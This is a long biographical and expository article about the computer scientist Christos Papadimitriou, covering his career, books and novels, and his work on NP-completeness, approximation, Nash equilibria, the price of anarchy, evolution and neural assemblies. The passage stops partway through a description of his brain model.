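# Christos Papadimitriou: his career from Athens and Princeton to Columbia

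## Where did Papadimitriou study, teach and write his books?

Christos Papadimitriou, born in Athens in 1949, is a Greek-American computer scientist who works on the theory of computation. He holds the Donovan Family chair at Columbia University in New York. His main field is complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a computational problem requires. He has also worked on databases, economics, evolution and the brain, and he helped found algorithmic game theory, which uses the tools of computer science to study strategic behaviour. His honours include the Knuth Prize (2002), the Gödel Prize (2012) and the IEEE John von Neumann Medal (2016). Readers outside the field are more likely to know him as a co-author of *Logicomix*, a best-selling graphic novel about the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

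### From Athens to Princeton

He came to computer science late, and partly by accident. He left school in Athens in 1967, the year army officers seized power in Greece, and went on to study electrical engineering at the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA, or Athens Polytechnic), where he took his degree in 1972. Apart from communication theory and control theory, little of it appealed to him. Then, in his final year, he found the definition of a Turing machine inside an article about pattern recognition, with no explanation attached. The Turing machine is an imaginary device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by a fixed list of rules, and with enough tape and time it can compute anything a modern computer can. Papadimitriou had no scientific library to turn to. He recalls in his essay *Alan and I*,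 in Communications of the ACM (2012), that he looked up the verb "to ture" in his English-Greek dictionary. (The computer scientist Donald Knuth later wrote to Communications of the ACM with some proposals for what the verb should mean.)

Serving in the Greek army under the junta helped Papadimitriou decide to leave the country, according to the Bodossaki Foundation's *Christos Papadimitriou, Donovan Family Professor of Computer Science, Columbia University*, a biography written for a Greek science award in 2026. He left for graduate school at Princeton. He told Joanne Hvala, in *Worldly Computation* (2018), that in 1972 he had no idea computer science existed. Princeton's electrical engineering department put him in its small computer science group, and he thinks this was probably because it misunderstood his English. Within a month he knew he wanted to study computer science.

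Papadimitriou arrived at Princeton in 1973. Bob Keller's course on automata introduced him to the theory that had grown from Turing's definition, and a semester later Jeff Ullman mentioned in passing a new idea, later named NP-completeness. It concerned questions that a program can answer, but perhaps only after an extremely long time, unlike those that Turing had shown no program can answer. Papadimitriou took his doctorate in 1976 under Kenneth Steiglitz, with a thesis on the complexity of combinatorial optimization problems, which involve finding the best of a finite but enormous number of arrangements.

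### The travelling salesman on a flat map

While still a student, Papadimitriou proved that the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete even when the cities are points in a plane.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving every case of a problem. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of cities, and the obvious algorithm is to try every order. For $n$ cities there are $(n-1)!/2$ round trips. With 20 cities that is about $6 \times 10^{16}$, and a computer that checks a billion trips a second would need roughly two years. With 30 cities the same computer would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe. Faster algorithms exist, but nobody has found one that complexity theorists would call efficient.

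They call an algorithm "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. (For 30 cities, $n^3$ is only 27,000.) The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The class NP contains those for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. "Is there a round trip of at most 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP, since anyone given such a trip can add up its legs. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

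A reduction translates one problem into another and shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. Suppose roads join some pairs of towns, and the question is whether a round trip along the roads can visit every town exactly once. This becomes a travelling salesman problem if the distance between two towns is 1 when a road joins them and 2 otherwise. A tour of $n$ towns has $n$ legs, so its length can equal $n$ only if every leg follows a road. Because the translation is quick, a fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem would also answer the road question quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it in this way. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin found the first such problems in the early 1970s, and Richard Karp's 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems included the road question.

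The trouble is that this translation picks whatever distances it likes, and points on a map allow no such freedom. Take four towns with a road between every pair. The recipe calls for four points that all lie at distance 1 from one another, and the plane contains no such set: three of them form an equilateral triangle, and the fourth would have to rise off the page. So one could reasonably hope that flat geometry made the problem easy. Papadimitriou ended that hope with a reduction that produces actual points in the plane. Michael Garey, Ronald Graham and David Johnson reached the same conclusion independently at about the same time. (The NP-complete version rounds the distances, since comparing sums of exact square roots raises a difficulty of its own.)

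Geometry does help in finding a nearly shortest tour. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Papadimitriou's former doctoral student Joseph Mitchell separately found polynomial-time methods that produce a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest length.

It is easy to misjudge how hard such problems are. In *A Conversation with Christos Papadimitriou* (2008), in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, he compared the travelling salesman problem with Leonhard Euler's similar-looking eighteenth-century puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg, which asks for a walk over every bridge exactly once. Euler's puzzle can be solved by counting, because in a connected city the walk exists if no land area, or exactly two, has an odd number of bridges. When a problem resists solution, Papadimitriou said, the complexity theorist asks "is it because it is really difficult or because I'm stupid?" A proof of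 NP-completeness is about the best answer anyone can give at present, but it is conditional, because the travelling salesman problem has a fast algorithm if P equals NP.

That condition still stands. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved. But a stronger belief about hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements is true", can all hold together. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows like $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c$ above zero, where $n$ is the number of true-or-false variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with an algorithm, found by an AI model,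 in which the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. OpenAI had announced a refutation a day earlier.

Neither result puts 3-SAT in P, and neither has had any practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

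Everyday experience suggests the opposite of the theory, and did so before these results. Papadimitriou joined Columbia University's faculty in 2017. The university's announcement of his appointment, *Christos Papadimitriou*, described NP-complete problems as ones that all the world's computers probably could not solve in the lifetime of the universe. That is fair for the worst large cases if P and NP differ, as is usually believed. But Fortnow (2026) observes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* that solvers have become so good on ordinary cases that people rarely meet hard ones unless they look for them.

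### Seven universities

Papadimitriou moved from Princeton to Harvard as an assistant professor in 1976. Bill Gates, then an undergraduate at Harvard, came to him with an idea about pancake sorting. The task is to put a stack of pancakes in order of size when the only move allowed is to slide in a spatula and flip everything above it. For example, flipping the top two pancakes in the stack 3-4-2-1-5 gives 4-3-2-1-5, and then flipping the top four gives 1-2-3-4-5.

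A simple method brings the largest pancake to the top, flips it to the bottom, and repeats with the rest, which takes about $2n$ flips for $n$ pancakes. Gates found a method that needs only about $1.67n$. He and Papadimitriou proved that it works, and that every method needs at least about $1.06n$ flips for some stacks. This lower bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, unlike the hardness implied by NP-completeness.

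Their paper came out in *Discrete Mathematics* in 1979, and other researchers found a slightly faster strategy about thirty years later. The puzzle has since gained some use in biology, because chromosomes mutate by similar reversals. Gates was a junior at the time, according to Papadimitriou's account, reprinted in Business Insider's *Professor who knew Bill Gates as a student at Harvard*, but Harvard SEAS's *Harry Lewis recalls Bill Gates and the pancake problem* describes him as a sophomore. By the time the journal accepted the paper, Gates had moved to Albuquerque to run Microsoft, then a small software company, and he showed no interest in the news. Papadimitriou remembers thinking, "Such a brilliant kid. What a waste."

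His later posts overlap. The dates below come mainly from *Christos H. Papadimitriou*, a list kept by the European scholars' academy Academia Europaea, and from *Christos Papadimitriou*, his Columbia Engineering faculty page.

| Years | University | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to about 1979 | Harvard | Assistant professor |
| 1979–83 | MIT | Assistant or associate professor |
| 1981–88 | NTUA, Athens | Professor of computer science |
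| 1983–88 | Stanford | Professor of computer science and operations research |
| 1988–95 | UC San Diego | Professor of computer science and engineering |
| 1996–2017 | UC Berkeley | C. Lester Hogan Professor |
| 2017– | Columbia | Donovan Family Professor |

The Bodossaki Foundation confirms the overlap between Athens and Stanford, saying that he taught in Athens for eight years from 1981 while he held a professorship at Stanford. The academy's list also places him at both MIT and Athens between 1981 and 1983, which is harder to explain. A period of leave would explain it, but that is a guess. The academy lists him as an assistant professor at MIT and the foundation lists him as an associate professor, which could both be right if MIT promoted him. The foundation's account omits San Diego and goes straight from Stanford to Berkeley.

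His work changed direction at Berkeley, where he began to look at biology, economics and eventually the brain through what he calls the algorithmic lens, the practice of studying markets, evolution or the brain as processes that compute. He served as associate chair of computer science and was the founding senior scientist of Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, according to Archimedes' *Christos H. Papadimitriou*.

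He left Berkeley after two decades because, he told Hvala, "a time comes when you either move on or get stuck." He said Columbia had top neuroscience, New York City "and Mihalis", all of which Berkeley lacked.

Mihalis Yannakakis is a complexity theorist and Papadimitriou's closest collaborator. They went to the same high school and university in Athens, then met at Princeton. Papadimitriou says Yannakakis was two years behind him, but their degrees are three years apart. According to NTUA, Yannakakis graduated in 1975 and finished his doctorate in 1979. Papadimitriou worked hard to win him over to what was then an obscure subject. He recalls thinking, once he had succeeded, that he had done enough for the field even if he never did any more computer science.

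Yannakakis directed research on computing principles at Bell Laboratories from 1991 to 2001, then worked at Avaya Laboratories and Stanford before joining Columbia in 2004. He and Papadimitriou kept collaborating despite the distance. Papadimitriou says that half of his own ten best papers are joint work with Yannakakis, and that the two once wrote a paper during a visit of an hour and a half, after a gap of many years. He said of his move to Columbia, "It's like coming back home, to a brother."

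In 2022 Papadimitriou co-founded Archimedes, an AI research institute in Athens, which he helps lead while still teaching in New York. The Academy of Athens made him a member in 2024.

### The textbooks

"Teaching is the only way I know to understand something," Papadimitriou said when he joined Columbia. He told Hvala that perhaps only writing a textbook gives a deeper understanding. He has written five textbooks, three of them with colleagues from the places where he studied and taught.

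*Elements of the Theory of Computation* (1982) grew out of a course he taught at Harvard with Harry Lewis. It introduces undergraduates to abstract machines, starting with simple automata, then covering the grammars that describe programming languages, and ending with Turing machines and the limits of what they can compute.

In the same year he published *Combinatorial Optimization: Algorithms and Complexity* with Steiglitz, his doctoral adviser. (Columbia Engineering gives 1998, the date of the Dover reprint.) The book suits advanced students of computer science, engineering and operations research. The first part covers problems with efficient algorithms, such as sending the most goods through a network. The later chapters cover NP-complete problems and how to handle them, either by accepting approximate answers or by searching through trial and improvement.

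*The Theory of Database Concurrency Control* (1986), which he wrote alone, is written for a narrower audience, database researchers. Suppose an account holds 100 euros, and two people withdraw 30 and 50 at the same time. If both programs read the balance before either updates it, the account ends up at 70 or 50 when it should hold 20. A schedule of such steps is safe, or "serializable", if it has the same effect as running the transactions one after another in some order. In studying this subject he returned to his thesis work, and in 1979 he proved that deciding whether a given schedule is serializable is NP-complete.

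Papadimitriou has called *Computational Complexity* (1994), which he also wrote alone, perhaps his most famous book. Graduate students use it to learn how problems are classified by the time, memory, randomness or parallel processors they need. P and NP are only two of the many classes it covers. Columbia University describes it as one of the most widely used textbooks in the field. Academia Europaea's *Christos H. Papadimitriou* (2012), a short biography, calls it and the books he wrote with Lewis and with Steiglitz the standard texts in their areas. These institutions honour or employ him, so their praise should be treated with slight caution.

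The last was *Algorithms* (2006), a compact undergraduate textbook he wrote with Sanjoy Dasgupta and Umesh Vazirani. It begins with arithmetic on large numbers, which leads quickly to cryptography, and then covers the main techniques for designing fast algorithms.

### The novels

Papadimitriou had never written even a short story when, in 1997, he saw a film in Greece about his favourite poet, Constantine Cavafy. He thought the film only moderately good, but he was moved that an artist had paid tribute to a hero, and in the theatre lobby he imagined a blue paperback titled *Turing*. He has placed that evening in summer in one account and in winter in another. He drafted the first chapter on the flight back to California and spent two and a half years on the book.

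*Turing (A Novel about Computation)* appeared in 2003. An AI program named Turing appears on the computer screen of a lovesick Greek archaeologist and teaches him the ideas behind computing, so the love story is also an introductory course. The Modern Novel's *Christos Papadimitriou : Turing*, a review written long afterwards, describes the title character as "what we would now call a generative AI", which was speculation in 2003. Papadimitriou's premise was that the internet descended from Alan Turing's universal machine, a single device that can run any program, and might bring Turing himself back.

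The editor of *Turing* insisted that Papadimitriou meet Apostolos Doxiadis, a Greek author who had written a novel about mathematics. At their first meeting, in the summer of 2001, they decided to write *Logicomix*, with Alecos Papadatos and Annie Di Donna as artists. It follows Bertrand Russell's attempt to put mathematics on a secure logical foundation, and Kurt Gödel's discovery that no system of axioms could do everything Russell's generation had hoped for. The authors and artists also appear as cartoon characters who discuss the story, a device that the reviewer for the American Mathematical Society (2013) singled out. The Greek edition came out in 2008, according to its publisher, Ikaros, and the English one in 2009. The book spent about a dozen weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list and was translated into more than thirty languages, which surprised Papadimitriou, given the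 subject.

His third novel, *Independence*, follows a family rather than a mathematical hero through the history of modern Greece, especially the dictatorship that had led him to go to Princeton.

In 2018 he was planning a sequel to *Logicomix* about the computing pioneers Turing and John von Neumann. Its working title was *The Birth*, and he was still looking for an artist. In its biography of him, the Bodossaki Foundation announced a graphic novel called *Genesis* for autumn 2026. This may well be the same project, since *genesis* is Greek for origin or birth, though the foundation does not describe the book's contents. By early December there was no public sign that it had appeared.

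## Which results won him his prizes?

Papadimitriou did most of his prize-winning work with other people. He studied approximation with Yannakakis, Nash equilibria with Constantinos Daskalakis and Paul Goldberg, and the price of anarchy (a measure of how much selfish behaviour worsens the overall outcome) with Elias Koutsoupias. He received the Knuth Prize and an IEEE medal for his career as a whole.

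### Approximation and MAX-SNP

NP-completeness concerns finding perfect answers, and few people need one. A delivery company would accept a route 1% longer than the shortest if a computer could find it in a minute. An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and always gives an answer within a stated factor of the best one. Some problems have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is a family of algorithms with one for every margin of error, however small. Arora's and Mitchell's methods for the travelling salesman problem in the plane are later examples. In 1988 nobody knew whether many other NP-complete problems had such a scheme.

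Ordinary reductions aren't enough, because they may not preserve the guarantee. Suppose a museum has 1,000 junctions joined by corridors, and wants to use as few cameras as possible while having one on at least one end of every corridor. No corridor can then join two junctions without cameras. So when the answer has to be perfect, finding the smallest set of junctions for the cameras is the same as finding the largest set of junctions with no corridors between them.

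Suppose the best plan uses 500 cameras. A simple algorithm goes through the corridors and puts cameras at both ends of any corridor that has none. It never uses more than twice the minimum, but it may put cameras at all 1,000 junctions. It is then useless for finding unconnected junctions, since it finds none when there are 500 to find.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis therefore used a stricter translation, which they named an L-reduction. Suppose it turns problem $A$ into problem $B$. The best value for $B$ may be at most $\alpha$ times the best value for $A$, and every solution of $B$ must convert back into a solution of $A$ whose error is at most $\beta$ times as large:

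$$\mathrm{OPT}_B \le \alpha\,\mathrm{OPT}_A, \qquad |\mathrm{OPT}_A - c_A| \le \beta\,|\mathrm{OPT}_B - c_B|$$

Here $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the values of the two solutions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. A solution of $B$ that misses the best value by a fraction $\varepsilon$ gives a solution of $A$ that misses by at most $\alpha\beta\varepsilon$. If $\alpha\beta$ is 10, an error of 0.1% in $B$ means an error of at most 1% in $A$. An approximation scheme for $B$ therefore yields one for $A$.

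They defined the class MAX-SNP with the help of logic. Its basic problems ask for a solution $S$ that meets as many small, local conditions as possible:

$$\max_{S}\ \bigl|\{\bar{x} : \varphi(\bar{x}, G, S)\}\bigr|$$

Here $G$ is the input, $\bar{x}$ runs over short lists of its elements, and the formula $\varphi$ involves only the elements on the list. In MAX-CUT, for example, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each condition here concerns one link and its two ends. The class also contains every problem that has an L-reduction to one of these basic problems.

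Every problem in MAX-SNP has an approximation algorithm with some constant factor. If each condition depends on at most $k$ yes-or-no choices, random choices meet each achievable condition with probability at least $1/2^k$. In MAX-CUT, for example, assigning each point to one of two groups by coin flip puts half of the links between the groups on average. The open question was whether algorithms could get arbitrarily close to the best value.

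Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that many of these problems either all have approximation schemes or all lack them. MAX-3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy as many conditions of a 3-SAT formula as possible, is complete for MAX-SNP, meaning that every problem in the class has an L-reduction to it. The reduction works because a condition on $k$ choices translates into a fixed number of 3-SAT conditions. MAX-CUT is also complete, and so is the camera problem when no junction has more than a fixed number of corridors. If any one of these complete problems has an approximation scheme, then every problem in MAX-SNP has one.

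Papadimitriou and Yannakakis did not know whether the MAX SNP-complete problems had approximation schemes. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved that MAX-3SAT has none unless P equals NP, which meant that the same was true of all the complete problems. Their proof is part of the work known as the PCP theorem, which shows how to write a mathematical proof so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols.

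The exact limits were still unknown. For MAX-CUT, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm in 1995 that always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best value. Later work showed that nobody could improve on this figure if the Unique Games Conjecture, a strengthening of the PCP theorem, was true. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, one of several results in theoretical computer science that Fortnow listed in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. So 87.8% is the limit for MAX-CUT unless P equals NP.

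The case against approximation schemes survived the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that same month, because it needs only the assumption that P differs from NP. The hypothesis had also supported sharper claims about how long good approximations must take. Those claims may still be true, as Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recover many of them from an older and weaker assumption, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms for 3-SAT that run in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, or with any other fixed power of $n$ below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they do not refute it. Under this assumption, getting within some fixed percentage of the best value for MAX-3SAT still takes nearly exponential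 time.

In 2023 Papadimitriou and Yannakakis shared the John von Neumann Theory Prize of INFORMS, a society for operations research and management science. The prize was for their combined work on complexity, and INFORMS's *Two Columbia University Researchers Awarded with the Esteemed John von Neumann Theory Prize* (2023) gives MAX-SNP as an example of a major contribution. The two have published more than 40 papers together, according to Young's *Theoretical Computer Scientists Awarded the John von Neumann Theory Prize* (2023), an article from Columbia's engineering school.

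### Nash equilibria and PPAD

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if the players must commit to fixed moves, because at least one of them could always do better by switching. It has one if they can randomize, with each player choosing each move a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize.

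Nash's theorem gives no practical way to find an equilibrium. One of his proofs uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards the moves that would currently do better. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this sort must leave at least one set of probabilities unchanged. No player wants to move away from that set, so it is an equilibrium, but Brouwer's theorem proves only that it exists.

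NP-completeness is the wrong tool for measuring how hard it is to find an equilibrium, because every game has one. If someone reduced 3-SAT to finding an equilibrium, any equilibrium would show whether a given formula had a solution. When the formula had none, the equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof of that fact, and most complexity theorists doubt that such short proofs always exist.

In the early 1990s Papadimitriou introduced PPAD, a class of problems in which a particular kind of argument guarantees a solution. The argument concerns a huge graph in which every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. Such a graph consists of separate paths and loops. A path that starts at a given node must end at another, so the graph has at least one node where a path ends. The task is to find any such node, or the start of another path.

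The difficulty is the size of the graph. It has $2^n$ nodes, too many to list, so the input is a pair of small programs that compute the next and the previous node. Following the path leads to its other end, but with $n = 100$ this may take about $10^{30}$ steps, too many for any computer.

Finding a fixed point can be reduced to following such a path. A large triangle is divided into many small ones, and each corner is coloured red, blue or green according to the direction in which the rule moves that point. A small triangle with all three colours lies close to a fixed point, since the rule moves its corners in conflicting directions. Each small triangle can be treated as a room, and each side with one red end and one blue end as a door. A room with all three colours has exactly one door, and every other room has two or none. If the edge of the large triangle is coloured suitably, only one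 door leads in from outside. Somebody who enters by it and never turns back can only stop in a three-coloured room.

This explains why finding an equilibrium belongs to PPAD. Papadimitriou, Goldberg and Daskalakis, who was then Papadimitriou's doctoral student, proved the much harder converse, that every problem in PPAD reduces to finding an equilibrium. They turned the paths into a continuous rule whose fixed points lie only at the ends of paths, and then built a game whose players compute that rule.

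A player with two moves, 0 and 1, can represent a number by the probability of playing 1. To multiply the numbers $x$ and $y$ of two players, add a third player with number $z$ and a referee. The referee does better by playing 1 if $xy$ is larger than $z$ and 0 if it is smaller, and the third player gains by matching the referee. If $z$ were larger than $xy$, the referee would play 0 and the third player would match it, making $z$ equal to 0, which cannot be larger than $xy$. If $z$ were smaller than $xy$, both would play 1, making $z$ equal to 1, which cannot be smaller than $xy$. So in equilibrium $z$ must equal $xy$. Similar groups of players add and compare numbers, and together these groups can carry out the whole calculation.

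That takes many players, but each deals with only a few others, so a small number of "lawyers" can play on behalf of all of them. The 2005 proof needed four lawyers, and the full paper proves the result for three. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two players soon afterwards, and published the full version with Shang-Hua Teng. The two-player result surprised many people, because two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss have had an efficient algorithm for decades.

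*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) explains that some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions. For three or more players, the theorem therefore concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

The Game Theory Society gave the three authors its Game Theory and Computer Science Prize in 2008. That year Papadimitriou told Dr. Dobb's that they had proved Brouwer's and Nash's theorems equivalent, and so "you can't find Nash equilibrium". The theorems are equivalent in the sense that their search problems reduce to each other, but "can't" is too strong because the hardness result depends on an unproven assumption.

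The result is awkward for economists because, if no efficient algorithm can find the equilibrium of some games, it is hard to see how ordinary buyers and sellers would reach it in a reasonable time. It is then also hard to see why the equilibrium should predict their behaviour. The usual reply is that the theorem concerns the hardest games, and real markets may be much easier. Efficient algorithms can also find some looser kinds of equilibrium, which players can approach by learning from experience.

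### Does the hardness of equilibria still stand?

As of early December 2026, PPAD is assumed to contain problems with no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. This is a stronger claim than that P differs from NP, because if P equals NP then everything in PPAD is easy, but PPAD might be easy even if P and NP differ.

In autumn 2026, AI models found slightly faster algorithms for 3SUM, all-pairs shortest paths and 3-SAT, refuting three widely held assumptions of this type. Fortnow's co-blogger William Gasarch had believed all three, along with the Unique Games Conjecture, and in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) he scored himself one out of four. In notes from two years earlier, he had observed that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make all of NP easy. He took this as a reason to believe that P differs from NP, but he knew of no comparable reason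 to believe the other three.

The hardness of PPAD has better support than those three did, because cryptographers have derived it from their own assumptions. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, list more than a dozen papers that do this, each relying on the security of some cryptographic scheme or problem. Several use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Others use repeated squaring, a calculation that seems to have no shortcut. The idea is to hide a long calculation inside a path, so that anyone who finds the end has done the calculation. Any of these assumptions could be false, but they are varied enough that if one were, others would still support the same conclusion.

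*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) adds a different kind of evidence. It shows that when programs can consult an idealized source of random answers, PPAD contains problems that are hard on average, not only in the worst case. Real computers have no such source, so this does not prove the assumption.

PPAD has a conjecture similar to the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis. In 2016 Papadimitriou, Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured that finding the end of a path takes close to $2^n$ steps, where $n$ here measures the size of the two programs that describe the graph. Their wording allows savings of logarithmic factors in the exponent. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new 3-SAT algorithms save only that much, so they do not contradict the conjecture.

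This conjecture also matters for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, with payoffs between 0 and 1. For two players, polynomial-time algorithms now reach an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.31. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, if the conjecture holds, some smaller positive values are out of reach for such algorithms. Deng and colleagues extend this result to every $\varepsilon$ below 1 in games with enough players.

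The same three authors also proposed a counterpart of the PCP theorem for equilibria. They conjectured that finding a rough equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even if a fixed share of the players may be dissatisfied and each player has only two moves and interacts with at most three others. OpenAI has now proved this conjecture, so the AI results have strengthened this part of Papadimitriou's work.

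### The price of anarchy

Papadimitriou came to game theory through the Internet. He told Dr. Dobb's that computer scientists mostly study things that somebody designed, but the Internet emerged from the interaction of millions of parties. He and Koutsoupias, a former doctoral student of his, asked how much worse the outcome is for everybody when each party pursues its own interests. Their paper *Worst-case equilibria* appeared at a conference in 1999.

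Suppose two jobs each need one hour on a machine, and there are two identical machines. Each job's owner wants a machine with as little work on it as possible. The best coordinated plan puts one job on each machine, so the busiest machine works for one hour.

Without coordination, each owner might flip a coin. There are four equally likely outcomes. In two of them the jobs land on different machines and the maximum load is 1, and in the other two they land on the same machine and it is 2. The expected maximum load is

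$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 = \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

This is a Nash equilibrium. If the other owner flips a coin, whichever machine I choose will carry my one-hour job plus an expected half-hour of the other job, so I gain nothing by switching. The equilibrium's 3/2 hours is 3/2 times the optimum of 1 hour.

The price of anarchy is this ratio for the worst equilibrium. The two-job game also has equilibria that cost nothing extra, with one job on each machine, but nobody is there to steer the owners towards them. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical machines the ratio never exceeds 3/2, whatever the number and length of the jobs. With more machines it can grow, though slowly. (They called it the "coordination ratio" at first. Papadimitriou introduced the catchier name in 2001.)

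The paper and two others shared the 2012 Gödel Prize, which honours outstanding papers in theoretical computer science. In its award statement, *The Gödel Prize 2012*, the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) credits the three papers with laying the foundation for the growth of algorithmic game theory.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos's *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* applied the price of anarchy to traffic. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, so everyone spends an hour. If half of them took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. The price of anarchy here is therefore 4/3, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it can't be higher in any network where each road's delay is a fixed time, which may be zero, plus an amount proportional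 to its traffic.

In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen asked how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that selfish participants produce a good result and a computer can work out that result quickly.

The work behind this prize is in some tension with his prize-winning work on Nash equilibria. The price of anarchy measures how bad outcomes can be when players are in equilibrium, but the PPAD result suggests that in some games they may never get there. Roughgarden later eased the problem by showing that in many games, including the traffic example, the same bounds hold on average for players who merely learn from experience and do about as well as their best fixed choice would have done.

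### Prizes for the whole career

Papadimitriou became the fifth winner of the Knuth Prize in 2002. ACM SIGACT's *2002 Knuth Prize* (2002) cites his "longstanding and seminal contributions to the foundations of computer science" and does not single out any result.

Papadimitriou received the IEEE John von Neumann Medal in 2016. The citation, which Columbia University quotes, credits him with "a deeper understanding of computational complexity" and of what it means for other subjects, from databases and AI to biology and economics. The medal, given by a society of engineers, is easy to confuse with the INFORMS prize also named after von Neumann, which he shared with Yannakakis seven years later.

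Besides the Academy of Athens, he belongs to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the US National Academy of Sciences and the US National Academy of Engineering. His other honours include the IEEE's Charles Babbage Award (2004), the Katayanagi Prize (2008), the EATCS Award (2015), the Technion's Harvey Prize (2019) and ten honorary doctorates, according to the Bodossaki Foundation. The foundation gave him its Excellence Award for technological sciences in 2026. When he was emailed about the Katayanagi Prize, he skimmed the message, thought that somebody else had won and that the organizers wanted him to give a talk, and asked for a week to think about it.

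## Why did he turn to the brain, and what has he built?

The Internet had led Papadimitriou to game theory, and it also persuaded him that computer scientists could study things nobody had designed. He told Hvala that computers and the Internet make people see the world in "an algorithmic light", much as mathematics has changed how scientists look at nature since the seventeenth century. By 2018 he had been looking at economics this way for thirty years and at evolution for about ten.

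In his work on evolution, Papadimitriou asked what sex is for. Sex breaks up successful combinations of genes, because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. *Sex as an Algorithm* (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016) compares this to a man who catches fish only to toss them back into the sea. It argues that sex favours alleles (variants of a gene) that do reasonably well in many combinations. Suppose one allele gives its carriers 10% more offspring alongside one variant of another gene and 5% fewer alongside a second, equally common variant. It averages 2.5% more, so in that generation it loses ground to an allele that gives 3% more with both. Without sex, the 10% combination would outgrow all the others.

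In 2014, with Erick Chastain and Umesh Vazirani, they showed that this process is mathematically the same as a game between genes. In each generation, an allele's frequency changes by a factor that rises with its average success, a rule that computer scientists already used as a learning algorithm. The proof assumed that fitness differences are small, but Meir and Parkes removed that condition in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (2015). A larger gap is that the 2014 paper did not show that the process settles down or steadily raises fitness, as *Game changing mutation* (2025) points out.

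Papadimitriou became fascinated by the brain around 2015, according to *Discovering How The Brain Works Through Computation* (Evarts, 2020). Neuroscientists know a great deal about single neurons and about which brain regions are active when somebody speaks or plans, but nobody can say how firing neurons produce a thought. Richard Axel, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, has said that the field lacks "a logic for the transformation of neural activity into thought and action". Papadimitriou wondered whether this logic might resemble a programming language that manipulates populations of neurons, as Python manipulates numbers. He told Evarts that he had always seen the brain as a computational problem, "because if it isn't, I don't know where to start."

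### How an assembly forms

The populations he meant are assemblies, sets of densely connected neurons that tend to fire together and stand for a word, object or idea. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed them in 1949, and neuroscientists have since found such groups in animal brains.

Papadimitriou and his co-authors study them in a simplified mathematical model of the brain, now called NEMO. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou, 2025) gives the typical values listed below.

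A brain area has $n$ neurons, typically a million. Any neuron has a synapse (a one-way connection) to any other in its area with probability $p = 0.01$, and each synapse starts with a weight of 1. Bundles of equally random synapses, called fibres, join some pairs of areas.

Time moves in steps. The input to neuron $i$ is the total weight of its synapses from neurons $j$ that have just fired:

$$I_i = \sum_{j\ \text{just fired}} w_{ji}$$

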